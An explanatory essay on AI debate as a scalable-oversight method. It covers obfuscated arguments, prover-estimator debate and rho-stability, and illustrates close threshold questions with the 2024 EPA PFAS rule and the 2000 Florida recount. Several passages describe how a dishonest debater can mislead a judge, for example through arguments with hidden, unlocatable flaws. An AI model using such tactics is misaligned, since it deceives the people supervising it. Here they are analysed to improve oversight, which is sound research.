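# Knife-Edge Questions in AI Debate: When the Answer Sits Near a Decision Threshold

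## How AI debate reaches a verdict and what makes a question too close

AI debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides which one argued better, and the verdict determines each debater's reward. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Researchers hope that debate will let such a judge supervise answers it could not have found or checked alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and later theoretical work has described which kinds of question it can settle.

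Many yes/no questions depend on whether some quantity is above or below a cut-off, such as whether the benefits of a rule exceed its costs, whether one candidate got more votes than another, or whether most studies find that a drug works. These questions are hard when the quantity is very close to the cut-off, because a small mistake in any one of many estimates may turn a yes into a no. When the quantity is far from the cut-off, the verdict can still be right despite a fair number of mistakes.

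### Why a judge needs help

Irving et al. sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, and the system can learn by copying them. People cannot do other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice or because an explanation of the flaw would also need checking. The search for ways to supervise AI systems on these hardest tasks is called scalable oversight.

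If a judge relies on one AI adviser to explain its answer and take questions, an adviser that is wrong can steer the judge away from the evidence that would show it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments with human and AI judges in which researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with two debaters on opposite sides. In the all-human version, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

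A second debater has a reason to bring that evidence back. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice, who goes first, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge might well side with him. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. They follow the single line of argument that decides the question, without listing every consideration about beaches and February weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beat her first answer.

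Longer arguments work the same way, except that the debaters split the main claim into subclaims, then split one of those, and so on until they reach something the judge can check. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to seven. She says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, so Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure again, so she splits it into one prime at 12 or 13 and one at 14 or 15. When Bob disputes the last of these, Alice has to name a number, and she says that 15 is prime. The judge can show that this is false by dividing 15 by 3.

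The judge in this exchange did a few additions and one division. A range of a million numbers would take about twenty halvings instead of four, but the final check would still involve only one number. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This result doesn't count how much the debaters have to compute.

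### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime example works because Bob can always tell which half contains the error, which he could not do if the range held numbers hundreds of digits long. Bounded debaters, meaning those with limited computation, may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people debating physics questions could often build such arguments deliberately, and researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The paper's simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so both debaters know it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because no prime factor lies below some value X and none lies above it. One of those subclaims must be false, but a debater who could reliably say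 which, at every split, would be able to factor the number, which nobody has the means to do. So the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof, and a judge who checks a single step of the dishonest argument will almost always find no error.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. The two debaters get different jobs. One, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer by breaking it into pieces. The other, the estimator, says how likely each piece is to be true. Before the first round the prover commits to yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. Then the debate runs like this:

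1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims whose truth or falsity would settle it.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they hang together. It may hold, for instance, that exactly one of them is false without knowing which.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
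4. The prover breaks the chosen subclaim down in turn, and the estimator assigns probabilities to the new pieces. These imply a probability for the chosen subclaim, which ought to match the earlier one. If it differs in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the gap; if it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. After a fixed number of rounds the judge decides the last and simplest claim directly, and the same scoring applies to the gap between the judge's answer and the estimator's probability.

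Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The stakes grow each round, so an estimator who starts with a false probability and later switches to the true one loses more than it had won.

To see why this helps, suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can consistently rate the main claim false, predict that exactly one subclaim is false, and give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is most likely true, in which case the 90 percent estimate is off by ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this with ten smaller pieces, the error falls to about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gets almost nothing, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

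Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the protocol is sound and, under two conditions, complete. Soundness means that a dishonest prover with a false claim cannot win on average. It holds for any way of breaking the claim down, with an estimator whose computing effort is comparable to the prover's. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can win. For this, the prover has to know the answers to its own subclaims, and its argument has to still support the claim when a few subclaims turn out slightly less certain than they looked. The second condition is needed because a dishonest estimator can also use the trick with the ten subclaims. Faced with a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims, it can deny the claim while conceding each subclaim at 90 percent, which leaves the honest prover only small errors to exploit. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the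 obfuscated one, and it rejects both. When the second condition fails, the judge therefore loses some true answers but does not accept false ones.

### Threshold, margin and knife-edge questions

The answer to many yes/no questions depends on whether a quantity *x* exceeds a threshold *t*. For these questions, whether an argument with small errors can still reach the right answer depends on the margin, |*x* − *t*|, which is the distance between the true quantity and the threshold. A knife-edge question is one whose margin is smaller than the error in the best possible estimate of *x*.

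Closeness in this sense depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a packet must contain at least 500 grams of rice and in fact contains 503. On a kitchen scale accurate to 10 grams, the 3-gram margin is small enough that the reading may fall on either side of 500, so the question is on a knife edge. For the same packet, the question is trivial on a laboratory balance accurate to a hundredth of a gram. People who test goods have rules for this problem. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) covers how to decide whether an item meets its limits when the measurement is uncertain, and its examples include a grocery scale and a blood sample. A common practice is to add a guard band, which means passing an item only if its reading clears the limit by a set allowance for error. Some good items then fail, much as prover-estimator debate rejects some true claims.

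The change from an easy question to a knife-edge one is gradual. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an estimate lands on the wrong side of the threshold about 2 percent of the time when the margin is 2σ, about 16 percent when it is σ, and 46 percent when it is a tenth of σ, which is barely better than a coin toss. These rates depend on the size of the margin relative to σ, not on its absolute size.

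In a debate, the measuring instrument is the whole procedure. The evidence contains errors before the debaters start, the estimator's probabilities are only approximate, and a human judge deciding the last claim can be wrong. Each error enters at a subclaim and passes up to the main claim, so its effect on the verdict depends on how much it grows along the way.

### ρ-stability and the drug example

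ρ-stability (ρ is the Greek letter rho) measures this growth. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim comes out wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. The larger ρ is, the more fragile the argument.

In symbols, let *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_q) be the true answers to the *q* subclaims, let *z*′ be the answers that somebody actually arrives at, and let *M* be the rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. The breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every probability distribution over *z*′,

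P(*z*′ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every *i* implies P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

The words "every probability distribution" make this a demanding condition. Independent mistakes in both directions would partly cancel, but the definition also covers mistakes that arrive together and all push the same way, as when twenty studies share one faulty laboratory test. (Readers who come to the protocol through the more accessible account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, will meet an older version in which each probability could depend on the subclaims before it. The way that version defined stability led to an error in the main theorem, and the 2026 paper corrects it by bounding the error of each subclaim taken singly.)

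Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the definition to a drug. The main claim is that a majority of the scientific literature supports the drug's efficacy, and each subclaim is that one particular study supports it. Suppose two thirds of the studies do. Reversing the majority would require critical flaws in one sixth of all studies, all of them favourable, since 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Picking the flawed studies at random from the favourable two thirds keeps the error probability of each study as low as possible, at ε = (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. This is enough to make the main claim wrong with certainty, and since 1 = 4 × 1/4, the claim is ρ-stable with ρ = 4.

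The same steps work for any share *s* above one half. The reversal has to remove *s* − 1/2 of all studies from the *s* that are favourable, so each favourable study faces a chance of (*s* − 1/2)/*s*, and

ρ = *s* / (*s* − 1/2).

The denominator is the margin. As the share approaches one half, ρ grows without limit:

| Share of studies in favour | Part of the favourable studies that must fall | ρ | Worst-case chance of a wrong verdict if each study is wrong with probability 2% |
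|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 66.7% | 25% | 4 | 8% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 11 | 22% |
| 51% | 2.0% | 51 | 100% |

A two percent error rate per study would be good in most fields, and it hardly matters when a literature splits two to one. When the split is 51 to 49, the same rate leaves no guarantee that the result is correct, because the errors could all fall where they reverse it. In the formula, ρ describes the argument and does not depend on how good anyone's judgment is. The question is on a knife edge when the error rate ε is large compared with 1/ρ.

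There is a second way to read the number, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, bring out in a newer protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims two-thirds support and there is in truth no majority. Then at least a quarter of the papers that she counts as favourable are not, and an opponent who picks one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of catching her. In general the chance is 1/ρ. A few picks will usually do at ρ = 4. If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the drug, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the claim, and Bob has to check all of them to be sure. (With whole papers to count, ρ here is 50; the formula above treats the literature as large enough to divide as finely as one likes.)

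### A close answer and a fragile argument

A large ρ does not always mean that the answer is close. Li and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, an argument in which all *n* steps have to hold. An error in any one step makes the argument fail, so ρ = *n*. A correct mathematical proof of a hundred steps has this form. Its ρ is 100, twice that of the 50 papers out of 99. The argument is fragile, but the theorem is not just barely true, because no quantity is near a threshold.

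Barnes, who had helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, raised this as a limit of the protocol in a comment on the 2025 account. She wrote that the protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Under the corrected definition, the exclusion is a matter of degree. An argument with three necessary steps has ρ = 3 and causes no trouble, but long chains do. This still excludes many arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments, too, were often long and dependent on every part, because an expert who sees an answer quickly may have to explain it to a layperson without the concepts that made it quick.

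The margin is a property of the question, whereas ρ depends on how the claim is broken down. An honest prover needs only one stable breakdown, however many unstable ones exist, so when a clear answer has a fragile argument, there may be a better argument for it. For example, an argument that a large number is composite might rest on a long proof that a primality test is reliable, in which every lemma has to hold. Someone who knew two factors could replace the whole proof with one multiplication. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give a more everyday example from code review. If a programmer argues that every line is correct, one bad line can break the argument. Broad test coverage supports the same conclusion, and with enough tests the argument survives doubts about one or two of them. Finding a stable argument may be hard, and sometimes the prover knows only a fragile one. The judge then cannot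 get the right answer from this protocol, even though both debaters know it.

For the literature that splits 51 to 49, a cleverer presentation does not help in the same way. However the prover arranges the studies, the majority is one percentage point wide, and a few bad studies on the favourable side would remove it. More accurate judgments of the individual studies would help. If the judge could establish beyond doubt what each of the 99 papers found, 50 against 49 would be a clear majority, and the question would not be on a knife edge despite its ρ of 50.

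The two cases are easy to confuse if you look only at a debate's outcome, because a prover with a true claim goes unrewarded in both. A more useful test is to ask what would have to change for the true answer to be different. For the drug, slightly different results in a handful of trials would be enough, whereas no small change in any measurement would make 15 a prime number. Practical questions can have both problems, as when two totals are nearly equal and each rests on a long chain of inference.

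## A close cost-benefit judgment: the 2024 US limits on PFAS in drinking water

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s to make products resist water, heat and stains. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals", and researchers have linked some of them to cancer, heart disease and low birth weight. In April 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on six of them in drinking water. The limit is 4 parts per trillion for each of the two most studied, PFOA and PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion for each of three others. A combined limit covers mixtures.

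The law required EPA to compare the benefits of these limits with their costs. In its official notice, *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), EPA estimated the benefits it could price at $1,549.40 million a year and the costs at $1,548.64 million, in 2022 dollars. The benefits exceed the costs by $760,000 a year, about 0.05% of either.

### What goes into the two sums

On the cost side, water systems have to test their water, inform their customers and, where they find too much PFAS, install filters or find another source. EPA (2024) expected 4,100 to 6,700 systems, serving 83 to 105 million people, to have to reduce their PFAS levels.

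Estimating the benefits takes more steps than estimating the costs: how much PFAS is in the water now, how far treatment will lower it, how much less will then end up in people's blood, and how much less often they will fall ill. EPA assigned dollar values to the effects of PFOA and PFOS on birth weight, heart disease and stroke, and kidney cancer. It also included the value of preventing some bladder cancers. Many water systems will use activated carbon filters, which remove organic matter as well as PFAS. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products linked to bladder cancer, so the filters should reduce that risk too. The prevented bladder cancers account for $380 million of the yearly benefits, about a quarter. Altogether, EPA expected 9,614 fewer deaths and 29,858 fewer illnesses by 2105.

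To add these to a dollar total, EPA used a value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. In EPA's *Final PFAS Rule Economic Analysis* (2024), this value rises with incomes from $11.6 million in 2024 to $19.1 million in 2105. For nonfatal illnesses, the agency counted medical bills and lost time. It then discounted future sums at 2 percent a year. The rate matters because much of the benefit comes late. A dollar 40 years from now counts as 45 cents at 2 percent, 31 cents at 3 percent and 7 cents at 7 percent.

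EPA ran its model 4,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The middle 90 percent of the results ranged from a yearly net loss of $622 million to a yearly net gain of $725 million. If the results are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about $410 million, more than 500 times the estimated surplus. The true net benefit could easily be hundreds of millions of dollars above or below zero, so it is unclear whether the benefits exceed the costs.

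The average of 4,000 independent runs of the model with this spread has a standard error of about $6.5 million, so another 4,000 runs with the same inputs but different random numbers could easily have produced a negative average.

### How small a change reverses the sign

If avoided deaths make up at least half of the benefits, lowering the value of a statistical life by a tenth of one percent, from $11.60 million to about $11.59 million, would make the costs larger than the benefits. The result is just as sensitive to the number of avoided deaths. A surplus of $760,000 a year over the 82 years of the analysis has a present value of about $31 million. At EPA's values, between three and nine fewer avoided deaths out of the 9,614 would eliminate this surplus, depending on how far in the future they fell.

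The surplus of benefits over costs would disappear if the bladder cancer estimate were only 0.2 percent too high. EPA assumed no bladder cancer benefit where a system chooses ion exchange, another way to remove PFAS, so a few more systems choosing it could make the net benefit negative. If the benefits arrive on average five years later than the costs, raising the discount rate from 2 to 2.01 percent removes almost the whole surplus.

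These adjustments are too small to argue about, but EPA also calculated several larger ones that people did dispute. One adds the cost of removing three more of the six chemicals, for which the agency had no good national data. Another assumes that water systems must dispose of used filters as hazardous waste. A third values non-fatal kidney and bladder cancers by what people would pay to avoid them, instead of by medical bills and lost time. The last two rows of the table combine these changes.

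| Version (millions of 2022 dollars a year) | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's main estimate | 1,549.40 | 1,548.64 | +0.76 |
| With treatment for three more PFAS | 1,549.40 | 1,631.05 | −81.65 |
| With hazardous-waste disposal | 1,549.40 | 1,647.64 | −98.24 |
| With willingness to pay for non-fatal cancers | 1,632.34 | 1,548.64 | +83.70 |
| Willingness to pay and three more PFAS | 1,632.34 | 1,631.05 | +1.29 |
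| All three changes | 1,632.34 | 1,730.05 | −97.71 |

The rows that add treatment for three more chemicals include the cost of removing those chemicals but not the health benefit, which EPA could not estimate in dollars at the national level.

Whether the 4-part limit is worth having is nearly a tie, but it is moderately clear that a looser limit has the largest priced net benefit. EPA also analysed looser limits on PFOA and PFOS alone, and estimated the net benefit at $105 million a year for 5 parts per trillion and $165 million for 10. The $165 million estimate is about one standard deviation above zero, so there is still roughly a one in six chance that the true value is negative.

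### What EPA could not price, and the dispute over the rule

The law required EPA to weigh the benefits and costs it could not put in dollars as well as those it could. The benefits without a dollar value include effects on the immune system, hormones and the liver, several cancers, and nearly all the benefits of removing the other four chemicals. EPA judged that these might well exceed the benefits it had valued in dollars, and it concluded that the rule's benefits justified its costs. Filling other gaps in the analysis could weaken the case for the rule. The agency assumed that PFOA and PFOS do harm at any concentration in the blood, which overstates the benefits if there is a safe level. It also left out the climate damage from making the filters and running the plants, arguing that the law covers only the cost of compliance. One commenter put the damage from the carbon filters alone at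 more than $160 million a year, about 200 times the surplus.

Utilities thought EPA's cost estimate was much too low. Plumbing & Mechanical's *American Water Works Association responds to EPA's final PFAS rule* reports that the association, which represents water suppliers, put the costs at more than three times EPA's figure. If the association is right, the priced costs exceed the priced benefits by about $3 billion a year. If EPA is right about the unpriced benefits, the full benefits are roughly double the costs. Many people on both sides therefore do not regard the question as close, even though the costs and benefits that EPA could price are nearly equal by its own estimates.

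The estimated net benefit had also fallen within a year, from over $400 million to about zero. Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Cost Estimates for PFAS Limits Complied With Law, GAO Says* (2025) puts the estimated costs of the 2023 proposal at $771.8 million, and GAO's *PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* puts the estimated benefits at about $1.2 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did not assess the quality of the benefit estimates. The 2023 figures were in 2021 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, so they are not directly comparable with the final ones.

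The rule was challenged in court almost immediately. Chemical makers and manufacturers called the limits arbitrary, while utilities mainly objected that polluters should pay instead of water systems and their customers, according to *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration* (LaMotte, 2026). Environmental groups joined the case to defend the rule, and 17 state attorneys general and the American Academy of Pediatrics filed briefs supporting it (NRDC, *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead*).

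Under the Trump administration, EPA has kept the limits of 4 parts per trillion on PFOA and PFOS. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind the limits on the other four chemicals and to let water systems apply for two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026), the agency gave only a procedural reason for the rescission, that its predecessors had taken the legal steps in the wrong order. In January, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to strike down those four limits without a full hearing. The court heard the case on 18 September 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, and NRDC expects a decision to take six to twelve months.

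### Arsenic in 2001

EPA had faced a similarly close judgment in January 2001, when it lowered the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It estimated the benefits at roughly $140 million to $198 million a year and the costs at about $181 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate or $206 million at 7 percent. The costs were within the range of benefits at the lower rate but above it at the higher rate.

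In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that the science could support only a range of benefits for the new arsenic limit, and a much wider one than EPA had published. Much of the evidence came from people in Taiwan whose drinking water had far more arsenic than American water does, so analysts had to extrapolate to low doses. If risk falls in a straight line with dose, the limit prevents a fair number of cancers, but if risk falls faster, it may prevent very few. The cancers also appear decades after exposure, so the total benefit depends on whether and how analysts discount them. Sunstein found that defensible choices on such points could put the benefits well below or well above the costs. He thought that no decision was obviously correct and that courts should be slow to overrule the agency.

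The Bush administration suspended the new limit in the spring of 2001 and asked for another review of the science. In September, a National Research Council panel reported that the cancer risks were higher than EPA had estimated, and the administration kept the limit at 10.

### Two debaters argue the sign

Suppose that Alice and Bob debate whether the benefits of the PFAS limits exceed the costs. Alice says they do and cites EPA's main estimate. Bob objects that the estimate omits the cost of treating three of the six chemicals, which EPA puts at $82.4 million. Alice answers that EPA also undervalued cancer by counting only medical bills and lost time. Once the judge accepts both corrections, the benefits exceed the costs by $1.29 million. Bob then says that disposing of used filters could cost another $99 million. Alice replies that the law did not treat the filters as hazardous waste when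 EPA made its estimate, and that the benefits total leaves out all prevented damage to the immune system. Bob responds that a quarter of the benefits she counts come from reducing chlorine by-products rather than PFAS.

Neither side has said anything false, and they could continue for a long time. When Alice and Bob argued about a holiday, the two-week passport settled the objection. Here, nearly every reply changes the sign again, so the verdict may depend on who speaks last. The argument is fragile (its ρ is very large), so a judge can follow each step and still not know who is right.

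Some of the disputed inputs are facts that nobody knows precisely, such as how many water systems exceed the limits, and more sampling would help with those. Others are value judgments about how much to spend to prevent a death, how heavily to discount a cancer forty years away, and whether an accidental benefit should count in favour of the rule. On these, the answer depends partly on the judge's own views, which are not precise enough to settle it. A judge who finds $11.6 million reasonable for a statistical life will probably find $11.5 million reasonable too, and the lower figure reverses the verdict. Until somebody picks a number, there may be no true answer for the judge to find. EPA's own starting value was the middle of a range of published estimates.

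If the debaters agreed to use EPA's inputs throughout, they could settle the question by calculation, but whoever chose those inputs would have made the value judgments instead of the judge.

A court can decide a case like this without deciding whose total is correct, but a debate judge who must answer yes or no to the original question cannot. In August 2026 the same appeals court upheld a separate EPA decision to classify PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had offered a competing cost model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule* reports that the court asked only whether EPA had stayed within "a broad zone of reasonable estimation", and held that it had.

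### Does a close choice matter?

One could object that none of this matters much, because if benefits and costs really are almost equal, society loses very little by choosing wrongly.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards discuss a general version of this argument, which they call flat maxima, in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). When the payoff from a decision varies smoothly, the curve is nearly level around its highest point, so a choice slightly off the best one loses little. Near the top, the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. In a choice between two options, the loss from picking the worse one is the difference between their payoffs, so it approaches zero as the payoffs become equal.

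Kassirer and Pauker made a similar point about medicine in *The Toss-Up* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1981). When doctors worked out the expected results of two treatments, they often found them nearly the same. Kassirer and Pauker suggested treating such a choice as a toss-up. Doctors need not agonise over it and can go by the patient's preferences.

This advice is good when the two options are known to be nearly equal, but weaker when only their estimated values are close. The expected loss is the true margin multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. With normally distributed errors, that product is zero at the threshold but peaks when the true margin is about three quarters of the errors' standard deviation. If the PFAS limits are actually worth $310 million a year more than they cost, an estimate with a standard deviation of $410 million will have the wrong sign 23 percent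 of the time, for an expected loss of about $70 million a year. The answer therefore matters a good deal, even though the question is on a knife edge by the definition used here.

Options with equal averages can also have very different outcomes. Suppose an operation gives a patient a 90 percent chance of 20 more years and a 10 percent chance of dying during surgery, while a drug gives 18 years for certain. Both average 18 years, but a parent of small children might care a lot which one the doctor picks. Kassirer and Pauker's advice to consult the patient fits this case well, as long as nobody takes "toss-up" to mean that either will do. Even if the total costs and benefits of the PFAS limits are equal, regulators still have to decide which group should bear the burden, the thousands of people whose deaths water treatment could have prevented or the tens of millions who would pay higher water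 bills, many of whom would never have become ill.

Better information is also worth most when a decision is nearly tied, because that is when it is most likely to change the decision. If EPA's range represents the uncertainty fairly, learning the true net benefit before deciding would be worth about $160 million a year on average, or 0.4 standard deviations. This is an upper limit, because no real study could settle everything and waiting has drawbacks too. The arsenic review shows that such a study can be worth commissioning, but a regulator who had called that choice a toss-up would have had no reason to ask for one.

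If a yes/no verdict sets the rewards in AI debate, the winner gets the same reward whether the benefits exceed the costs by $760,000 or by $7 billion. A judge who gets the sign wrong on a near tie may cost the public almost nothing, but still gives the whole reward to the wrong debater. On questions like this one, the verdict is almost random with respect to the truth, so honesty brings no advantage on average. If judges also tend to favour the debater who sounds more confident or speaks last, training will reinforce that instead.

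## A close count: the 2000 presidential vote in Florida

Unlike setting the PFAS limits, counting votes needs no discount rate or price for a human life, but a close election can still be hard to settle. In November 2000 the US presidency depended on a close count in Florida, because neither George W. Bush, the Republican, nor Al Gore, the Democrat, could win a majority in the Electoral College without the state's 25 electoral votes. Florida certified 2,912,790 votes for Bush and 2,912,253 for Gore, a margin of 537 out of nearly 6 million, or 0.009 percent.

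These totals left out about 176,400 ballots with no valid vote for president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Still Had Votes to Win in a Recount, Study Finds*. That is more than 300 times the margin. Some of these ballots were undervotes, where the machine detected no choice, and the rest were overvotes, where it detected more than one. Most Floridians voted by pushing a small perforated rectangle, called a chad, out of a punch card. If they pushed too lightly, the chad might hang by a corner or show only a dimple. Others filled in an oval or an arrow on a paper ballot read by an optical scanner.

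Bush's lead in Florida was 1,784 votes on election night, 327 after a machine recount, 930 once overseas ballots were counted, and 537 when the state certified the result. On 8 December the Florida Supreme Court ordered a statewide hand recount of undervotes. The US Supreme Court halted it a day later and then ruled that it could not continue under standards that differed from county to county. Gore conceded on 13 December.

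### What the rejected ballots showed

In 2001, eight news organisations hired NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to examine the rejected ballots. Keating (2002), who helped run the review for the Washington Post, describes how it worked in *Democracy Counts*. NORC's reviewers saw 175,010 ballots, which the Los Angeles Times' *Many Voters Simply Did It Wrong* divides into 61,190 undervotes and 113,820 overvotes.

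Three people looked at each undervote independently. NORC had screened out political activists and tested the reviewers' eyesight, and each team used a light box to keep the lighting the same. County officials held up the ballots because Florida law did not let the reviewers touch them. The reviewers recorded only which marks they saw, such as a dimple or a chad with two loose corners. The news organisations then used computers to apply different standards for what counted as a vote to the same records. For most overvotes NORC used one reviewer, since trials in three counties had produced little disagreement.

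The table gives Keating's results. Where three people had reviewed a ballot, he counted a vote if at least two had seen a mark that met the standard.

| Ballots included | Standard | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected ballots in the state | Each county's own standard | Gore by 171 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | Fully punched chads, limited marks on optical ballots | Gore by 115 |
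| All rejected ballots in the state | Any dimple or optical mark | Gore by 107 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | One loose corner or any optical mark | Gore by 60 |
| Four counties where Gore asked for recounts | As requested | Bush by 225 |
| Undervotes in the whole state | As the Florida Supreme Court ordered | Bush by 430 |
| The same recount as counties were carrying it out | Varied by county | Bush by 493 |

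In these results, the choice of which ballots to count mattered more than how to treat dimpled chads, the main subject of public argument in 2000. Under the loosest standard, the undervotes gave Bush a net gain of 300 votes, while the overvotes gave Gore a net gain of 885. Many of the usable overvotes came from people who had filled in the oval beside a candidate's name and then written the same name on the write-in line. Under Florida's rules, the write-in was void but the first mark was valid. Some counties checked for such ballots on election night, and others never did.

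Neither campaign knew any of this. Gore's lawyers concentrated on recounting punch-card undervotes, which would have helped Bush, and never pressed for the overvotes to be counted. Bush's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that a recount without the overvotes was unfair, although Bush would probably have lost the election if it had included them.

Other analyses found different margins. The Los Angeles Times used the same NORC records and found Gore ahead by 42 votes under the recount law of Texas, which Bush had signed as governor, and Bush ahead by 908 under a strict standard without overvotes. The Miami Herald and USA Today ran a separate review of about 64,000 undervotes. *Newspapers complete Florida recount*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that their review put Bush ahead by 1,665 votes if any mark counted and Gore ahead by 3 if only clean punches did.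 So the standard for marks can change the winner when the recount is limited to undervotes, too.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Kirk Wolter, who directed the Florida ballots project at NORC, told the Los Angeles Times that the result was "too close to call". NORC's *2000 Florida Ballots Project* (2015), the archive record of the data, states that the aim was to compare the reliability of ballot systems, not to declare a winner.

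NORC reported that its reviewers agreed more than 97 percent of the time. That figure counts each candidate's position on the ballot separately, and nearly all of the ten presidential positions on each ballot were unmarked. Keating instead examined the 24,006 ballots on which at least one of three reviewers saw a vote for Bush or Gore, counting dimples as votes. All three saw a vote on 15,884 of these ballots and disagreed on the other 8,122, which is a third of the total and 15 times the certified margin. Counting a vote only if two corners of the chad were loose raised the share of disputed votes on the most common type of punch card from 37 to 43 percent.

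The outcome also depends on how many of the three reviewers must see a vote before it counts. On the 24,006 ballots, Bush gains a net 568 votes if all three must agree, 242 if two are enough, and 20 if one is. Requiring three reviewers instead of two therefore shifts the margin 326 votes toward Bush, more than Gore's 107-vote lead under the dimple standard. The reviewers' politics also had some influence. On the same type of punch card, Republican reviewers had about 28 percent higher odds than Democratic reviewers of reporting a mark beside Bush's name.

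Even the set of rejected ballots was not stable. A chad can fall out each time a punch card goes through a machine, and optical scanners can react to humidity. In Orange County, more than 400 ballots that the machines had rejected on election day later looked no different from ballots they had accepted. Of these, 249 were for Gore and 184 for Bush. Gore's net gain of 65 votes is larger than his smallest lead in the table, which is 60.

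Misreading 269 of Bush's 2.9 million ballots as votes for Gore would reverse the certified result. This gives a ρ of about 10,800, so an error rate of one ballot in 10,800 is enough if every error favours the same side. The question is therefore on a knife edge for any count with errors of a few hundred votes.

Which candidate more Floridians meant to choose is a fairly easy question, because the margin is much wider than in the count of valid votes. Gore's name appeared on 80,772 overvotes and Bush's on 40,073. In Palm Beach County, which used a "butterfly" ballot that listed candidates on two facing pages with one column of holes between them, 8,170 people punched both Gore and a candidate next to him, while 1,668 punched both Bush and the candidate next to him. No recount could have awarded these votes to anyone. Mebane (2004), in *The Wrong Man is President!*, estimated that Gore would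 have won by more than 30,000 votes if the whole state had used its best voting equipment. His estimate depends on a model of what voters would have done, but half that margin would still put Gore far ahead. Knowing whom voters meant to choose does not, however, tell a judge who received more valid votes.

Some ballots that officials had already counted were also in dispute. Imai and King's *Did Illegal Overseas Absentee Ballots Decide the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* points out that Gore led by 202 among votes from election day, and that Bush's lead came from overseas ballots. CBS News' *Report Questions Fla. Absentee Ballots* describes a New York Times investigation that found 680 questionable votes among the 2,490 overseas ballots accepted after election day. The Times concluded that Bush would probably still have won without them.

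### Halving the count down to one ballot

If every ballot had a clear meaning, and two debaters knew what was on each one, a debate could settle even a one-vote margin. Suppose Alice says that Bush leads by 537. As in the debate about primes, she divides the ballots into two halves and gives Bush's lead or deficit in each. Bob disputes her figure for one half, and she divides that half again. The disputed set shrinks from 6 million ballots to about 5,800 after ten rounds, six after twenty, and one after 23, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million.

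The judge checks 23 additions and looks at one ballot. If Alice called it a vote for Bush and the mark is beside Gore's name, she loses. If her first figure was true, she can give true figures throughout, and any ballot Bob leads the judge to will match her description.

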